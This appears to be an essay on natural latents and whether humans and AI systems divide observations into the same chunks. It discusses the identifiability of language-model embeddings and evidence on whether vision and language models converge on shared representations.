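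Eisenstat's conditions for approximate agreement also require that a latent be recoverable from enough of the given variables. But counting variables can be misleading, since the colours of many neighbouring points give less information about the shape of a region than the colours of scattered ones. He therefore proposes adding a relation, perhaps based on distance, that specifies which sets of variables are informative enough, but notes that the theory does not explain where this relation comes from. In this version, the agents need side information about how the variables are arranged as well as the variables themselves.

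### Given variables as questions

Demski prefers to treat the given variables as questions of interest, which may concern things that nobody can observe directly. The underlying probability space then represents reality before anyone has divided it. He advises against treating the variables as observations, writing that "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them".

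Under this interpretation, the given variables are side information. The agreement theorem applies only to agents with the same list of given variables, and a recoding across those variables can change the result. Suppose an archive again stores copy 2 as a list of its differences from copy 1. The local page then matters only for questions about copy 1, so it goes into the same notebook as the first serial number and is no longer a separate latent.

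The interpretation adds a possible justification for the list. The manager of an information desk can record what guests ask before deciding how to organize the answers. If guests ask about individual newspapers, the shared pages emerge as latents even though nobody asked what the newspapers have in common. This is a real answer to the charge of circularity, because the purpose that selects the questions does not refer to the latents.

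The answer fails when the questions already contain the concept. Suppose we ask for all of X in one question and for N, an arbitrary function of X, in another. N is then the latent common to both, as in the trivial division with X1 = X and X2 = N. Someone who asks whether an animal is a dog cannot cite the resulting latent as evidence that "dog" is a natural concept. Anyone defending the answer therefore has to show, case by case, that one could have the questions without already having the latent.

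### Variables one can change

The philosopher James Woodward, in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, judges variables by how well they serve the goals of causal reasoning. He recommends variables that one can set independently of the others and whose manipulation has unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a poor choice. It is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind one raises.

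Data can sometimes reveal that variables are badly defined. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Lorenzo Casini, Alessio Moneta and Marco Capasso show that such variables can mislead standard methods of causal discovery, and they use independent components to detect them. Their method tests variables that someone has already proposed. The components themselves would make poor chunks because, like factors, they are independent.

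In *Green and Grue Causal Variables*, Frederick Eberhardt asks whether interventions or a preference for simplicity can decide between two equivalent descriptions of a causal system that use different variables. For example, suppose a river's level B is the sum of rainfall A and independent inflow N from other sources. Rainfall causes the level if the system is described with A and B, but neither variable causes the other if it is described with A and N. Using a sluice to hold the river at a fixed level intervenes on B alone in the first description, but in the second it changes N by an amount that depends on the rainfall. Which interventions count as simple therefore depends on the description. A preference for fewer causal arrows would favour A and N, which would again make poor chunks.

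Woodward's requirement that one can set each variable independently resolves one earlier difficulty, that the die's chunks can have the same joint distribution as two copies of a newspaper. One can alter the headline on one newspaper without altering the other, but one cannot change the half in the first chunk and leave it unchanged in the second, because both chunks describe the same fact about one die. The requirement also excludes the grouping in which the first serial number belongs to both chunks. Whether such changes are possible is also side information, since the distribution does not contain it, but one can discover it without knowing what the copies have in common.

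Two particles on a line can be described by their positions or by their midpoint and separation, and both descriptions meet the requirement. One can move either particle and leave the other in place. One can also shift both by the same distance, which changes only the midpoint, or move them apart symmetrically, which changes only the separation. The requirement therefore does not decide between the two descriptions, although they can have different natural latents.

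## Whether humans and AI systems would share a division

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system. If Alice has a natural latent over some chunks of an observation, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that she can translate it into Bob's terms, provided that Bob uses the same chunks, makes the same predictions about them, and has a latent that mediates between them. A latent mediates between chunks if they are independent given the latent. The proof only requires Bob's latent to mediate between Alice's chunks, however Bob himself divides the observation. When their divisions differ, translation therefore depends on whether a latent that mediates between Bob's chunks also mediates between Alice's.

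### When the AI's chunks are finer

Call Alice's chunks H1 and H2 and Bob's A1 and A2, and suppose that each of Alice's is a function of the corresponding one of Bob's:

H1 = g1(A1), H2 = g2(A2).

Suppose Bob has sharp photographs of two rooms and Alice has blurred copies of them. Let M be Bob's mediator and N be Alice's natural latent.

1. Given M, A1 and A2 are independent.
2. A function of A1 alone and a function of A2 alone are then also independent, so H1 and H2 are independent given M.
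3. M is therefore a mediator over Alice's chunks as well as Bob's.
4. N is a redund over Alice's chunks, so it is a function of M.

The errors do not grow in the approximate case. Discarding detail from two chunks cannot increase the information they share, so I(H1;H2|M) ≤ I(A1;A2|M), and the earlier inequality gives

H(N|M) ≤ I(A1;A2|M) + H(N|H1) + H(N|H2).

The argument also works if Alice's chunks combine several of Bob's, as long as none of Bob's chunks is part of more than one of Alice's. Suppose Alice divides Carol's coin flips into two batches of 1000, while Bob treats all 2000 flips as separate chunks. Any latent that makes the single flips independent also makes the batches independent. The latent therefore determines which side came up more often in the first batch, to within the same 0.058 bits.

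The drawback of this guarantee is that a mediator over fine chunks must account for more correlations. In the Ising model, the common direction is enough to make two distant regions independent, but a latent that makes every magnet independent of the rest, including its neighbours, must contain far more information. Bob may have good reason not to keep that much information.

### When the AI's chunks are coarser

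If Bob's chunks are functions of Alice's, his mediator may omit information that her chunks share. Consider the two gas cylinders whose pistons push against each other, with each cylinder as one of Bob's chunks. The cylinders share only their pressure, so pressure is his natural latent. Alice's chunks are two regions inside the first cylinder, and these share a temperature as well as a pressure. Gas at a given pressure can be hot and thin or cool and dense, so Bob's latent does not determine hers. Because both of her regions lie inside one of his chunks, his latent need not include what they have in common.

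In the other direction, the theorem still guarantees that Alice's latent determines the pressure Bob's two chunks share, provided her latent mediates between all the regions she distinguishes. In general, the agent with the finer division can express the other's natural latents, but not necessarily the reverse.

### When the divisions cross

Suppose two rooms have separate thermostats. Each morning, someone sets each thermostat to 18 or 22 degrees by a separate coin flip. The thermometer in each room gives one reading in the morning and one in the evening, and both match the setting exactly. Alice groups the four readings by time, and Bob groups them by room.

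| Division | First chunk | Second chunk | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time (Alice) | Both rooms in the morning | Both rooms in the evening | The two settings, 2 bits |
| By room (Bob) | First room, morning and evening | Second room, morning and evening | A constant, 0 bits |

Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every set of readings. Bob's chunks are independent, so his constant leaves no dependence between them unexplained, but Alice cannot recover the settings from it. If they exchange divisions, Bob has a latent with two bits of information, while Alice's chunks share nothing that could correspond to it.

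This case has a remedy because both agents use the same four readings as pieces. A latent that makes all four readings independent must determine both rooms' settings, because each setting appears in two of the readings. If Bob's latents mediate between the pieces, Alice can group the pieces as she likes.

The remedy fails when one agent uses variables that each combine several of the other's chunks. For example, Alice describes the two particles by their positions and Bob by their midpoint and separation. If we treated all four quantities as pieces, a latent that made them independent would have to determine the midpoint and separation exactly, because both are functions of the positions, so Bob would have to store the whole observation.

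### The divisions that come with the input

People and present AI systems both receive observations that are already divided into parts. A person's eyes and skin respond to particular places at particular moments. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training usually also divides the data into what the model is given and what it must predict. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes several of these divisions.

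| System | Pieces | What it predicts from what |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Tokens | The next token from the earlier ones |
| BERT | Tokens | Hidden tokens from the rest of the text |
| Contrastive Predictive Coding, for images | Square patches | Later patches from earlier ones |

Two models can split the same word into different tokens, such as "un" and "happiness" in one and "unh" and "appiness" in the other. This matters little for large chunks of text. Each half of a document consists of whole tokens for both models and whole words for a human reader, apart from any token that straddles the boundary. The ordinary human divisions of a document into sentences and paragraphs are therefore coarser than a model's division into tokens, which is the favourable case.

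The division into context and next token is less favourable. A reader may ask what two consecutive chapters of a detective story have in common, such as the identity of the murderer. The next token is only a tiny part of the second chapter, so a latent that mediates between the first chapter and the next token may encode only that the next word is almost certainly "the".

A model that predicts the whole second chapter well has to keep more than that. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the earlier text affects later predictions through numbers stored for every earlier token. Together these numbers mediate between the chapters, but they can amount to a copy of the first chapter, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing of interest. A compact latent somewhere between the two would be useful, but the training objective does not indicate where to find one.

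### What next-token prediction identifies

Roeder and colleagues used the division between input and target to prove that some learned representations are identifiable. In the models they study, the probability of a target y given an input x is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers all the candidate targets y′. For a language model, f(x) is a vector that the network computes from the context, called the embedding, and g(y) is a vector for each possible next token, called the unembedding. Choose a reference token y0. The sum cancels when one compares the two tokens' probabilities:

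log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y0)].

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ makes the same predictions, then for every context and token

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y0)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y0)].

For vectors with m entries, one can choose m tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Solving the resulting m linear equations for f(x) gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every context. This requires at least m + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, far more than the number of entries in its vectors.

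The proof relies on the division throughout, because f depends only on the context and g only on the next token. The embedding mediates between these two chunks, since the model's prediction depends on the context only through f(x). But it is not a redund, because the next token is normally compatible with many different embeddings, so it is not a natural latent over the two chunks. Under the theorem's conditions, f(x) contains the same information as the list of next-token probabilities. The two models agree on those probabilities by assumption, so it follows immediately that their embeddings contain the same information. The theorem adds that the relabelling between the embeddings is linear.

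Recoding a text can change what a model has to represent to predict it. Suppose every letter of a text is "e" or "t", chosen by a fair coin. The next letter does not depend on the context, so the model's embedding of the context can be constant. Suppose we then replace each letter after the first with the number of places it comes after the previous letter in the alphabet, wrapping around from "z" to "a". After an "e" the next number is 0 or 15, and after a "t" it is 0 or 11. A model that predicts these numbers has to represent the most recent original letter, even though anyone can convert either text into the other.

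*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models whose vectors have different lengths or do not use all the available directions. Any parts of an embedding that have no effect on predictions can differ arbitrarily between models. Once these parts are projected away, two models with the same next-token distribution are again related by an invertible linear map. The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none. One such property is that a flat boundary in the embedding space separates texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

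All these results compare models that assign probabilities to the same tokens in the same contexts. Engineers chose that division into tokens and contexts before training began. Because the theorems assume a shared division, they give no evidence that a person and a model, or even GPT-2 and BERT, have one.

### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their embeddings are close to linearly related. They take a model whose embeddings form one cluster for each most likely label and build a second model by rearranging the clusters and the labels' unembeddings together. Each input keeps its most likely label, but the neighbouring, less likely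 labels change. Lengthening the unembeddings concentrates the probability on the most likely label, so the difference in predictions shrinks while the embeddings stay fixed.

In the simulation, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear function turns one set of vectors into the other, stayed at about 0.001. This shows only that linear relabelling fails. If whole clusters move, a nonlinear function can still turn one set of embeddings into the other, so the two models may have the same latent by the looser standard of the natural-latent theorem.

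Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two small image classifiers that differed only in their training runs. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a correlation of only 0.55. This pair shows that equal performance is a poor guide to similar representations, but it does not test the theorem because the classifiers' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

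A stricter comparison, between the models' logits (the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion to probabilities), does give a guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the mean squared difference between the logits is small enough, the embeddings must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence also bounds the logit difference when no probability is below some value τ, but the bound contains the factor 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice.

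In one experiment, small "student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" network. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students that minimized KL divergence classified 48% of the images correctly and had a correlation of 0.52 with the teacher's embeddings. Students that matched logits classified 49% correctly and had a correlation of 0.76. In another test, attributes of birds, such as the colour of the crest, could be read from the teacher's embeddings but hardly at all from the KL students, though those students predicted the species well. This matters for translation between humans and AI because people may care about the attributes that disappear. The students and the teacher had the same inputs and labels, so sharing a division did not prevent the loss.

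### Do vision and language models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite a more hopeful body of evidence, which began with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They tested this on 1024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image-caption pair, they list the ten pairs with the nearest images and the ten with the nearest captions. The neighbour overlap is the share of the ten that appear in both lists, averaged over all pairs. By chance it would be about 0.01.

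Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models on these images, so the lists shared between one and two members. The overlap fell to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions, but it remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Two models of the same modality, such as two vision models, kept a stable overlap as the collection grew. With more cars to choose from, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

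In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned the trend towards greater similarity in larger models. Wider networks can score higher on some measures by chance, and deeper ones offer more combinations of layers to pick the best match from. They estimated these effects by shuffling the paired data and recalculating the scores. After this correction, measures that compare all the distances at once lost most of their upward trend, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

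Two later papers dispute what this means. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connect all the samples by the shortest network of links and compare which links the two models use. They find convergence on this large-scale measure too, but it weakens when the lengths of the links must also match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that about 88% of the shared links join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local one. They also attribute part of Gröger and colleagues' result to the correction itself. They attribute part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the fact that a sample's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. In their view, the studies disagree mainly because some test for a stronger form of agreement than others, and whether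 models converge on all the distances remains open.

The most recent test supports a version of the original trend, in which better language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues had found that this trend no longer held. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model on several sets of captions. The table shows the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its overlap with the vision model.

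| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Caption quality evidently matters more than caption length. With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with the overlap.

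Text models can resemble one another much more closely. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one text encoder's vectors into another's without seeing any text encoded by both. In one test on 65,536 texts, split into batches of 8192, the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any other vector in its batch 99% of the time. The mean rank of the correct target was 1.19, compared with about 4100 for guessing. A baseline using optimal transport, a standard method for matching two sets of vectors, almost never ranked the correct target first.

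### What these experiments hold fixed

An image and its caption are two chunks of one observation. If a vision model given only the image and a language model given only the caption represent the same information, both chunks must contain it, so it is roughly a redund. One would then expect Koepke and colleagues' result, because a caption rarely mentions a car's pose, so pose cannot be redundant across the two, while "car" usually is. Better captions describe more of the image and so raise the overlap. None of this shows mediation, because the image and the caption may share information that neither model represents.

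The experimenters also supply the chunks, since they choose the images, pair each with a text about the same scene, and test whether the models arrange the pairs alike. Koepke and colleagues found less agreement when one image could have several valid captions, so the one-to-one pairing contributes to the score. vec2vec doesn't need pairs, but both encoders still receive whole texts, written by people and already separated into documents. Its success is strong evidence that encoders trained on similar text acquire similar geometry, but it does not show that a system with different data would divide the world into the same items.

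Vision models divide their input into patches and language models into tokens, yet the two still show some agreement. This is modest evidence that a common latent does not require identical pieces. The lower overlap between modalities is also hard to interpret, because changing the modality changes the data and the content as well as the division.

These tests measure people's concepts only indirectly, through the photographs they take and the captions they write. Agreement with human-written captions therefore partly measures how well a vision model recovers what people thought worth mentioning. Comparing networks with brain recordings would address the question more directly, but Gröger and colleagues warn that the choice of similarity measure can change which network looks most like the brain.

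### How much people and the world contribute

Wentworth and Lorell's best argument for shared concepts comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Learning an arbitrary rule for which of them contain a dog would take about that many labelled examples. Yet people usually understand what someone means by "dog" from one to five examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that learners must have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and that different people's lists must largely agree.

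Different people also see different dogs, so their chunks need not overlap. Suppose Alice has seen two large groups of dogs and Bob has seen two others. If all four groups are independent given dogs' general properties, and one can estimate those properties from any one group, the properties are an approximate natural latent over every pair of groups. Alice and Bob then share the latent although they have no group in common. They still need to agree on what counts as one dog, and having similar eyes and brains helps people do that. The speed of human word learning is therefore good evidence that humans share a division, but weaker evidence that other minds share it.

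Physics gives people and AI systems a common reason to keep distant places separate, but it allows several ways to divide things locally. People have also changed the world in ways that favour their own categories. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, manufacturers build minivans and pickup trucks but few vehicles in between, so an AI that examined vehicles without reading about them could find the same two clusters. Similarly, many police officers and courts apply the same laws, and an outsider could learn those laws by observing any large sample of them. Text reflects human categories more directly, because writers have already chosen which objects to name and which events to report. A system that learns mainly from human text and captioned images therefore receives much of the human division with its data. Such systems are likely to agree with people, but this is little evidence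 about systems that learn from other sources.

Differences between what humans and AI systems sense are a reason to doubt that they share a division. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of heat gradients, and a bat's of echoes. An AI system can likewise learn from radar, network traffic or other machines' logs. If it makes no predictions about anything Alice observes, the theorem does not apply. If it does make such predictions, having extra sensors does not by itself stop the theorem from applying, provided that the system's latents still make her chunks independent.

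A difference of scale matters mostly because a coarse division can miss latents that a finer one captures. A system that records every millisecond of a conversation can still determine what two sentences share, if its latents mediate between the milliseconds. But a crop model that treats each field as a single point may have no latent for a disease that two neighbouring plants share, because both plants lie inside one chunk.

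Variables that a system constructs for itself are the hardest case. A network whose camera separates places just as an eye does may still recode the picture into quantities that each depend on the whole picture, just as the midpoint and separation of two particles each depend on both positions. The camera's layout then does not guarantee which chunks the network's compressed latents mediate between.
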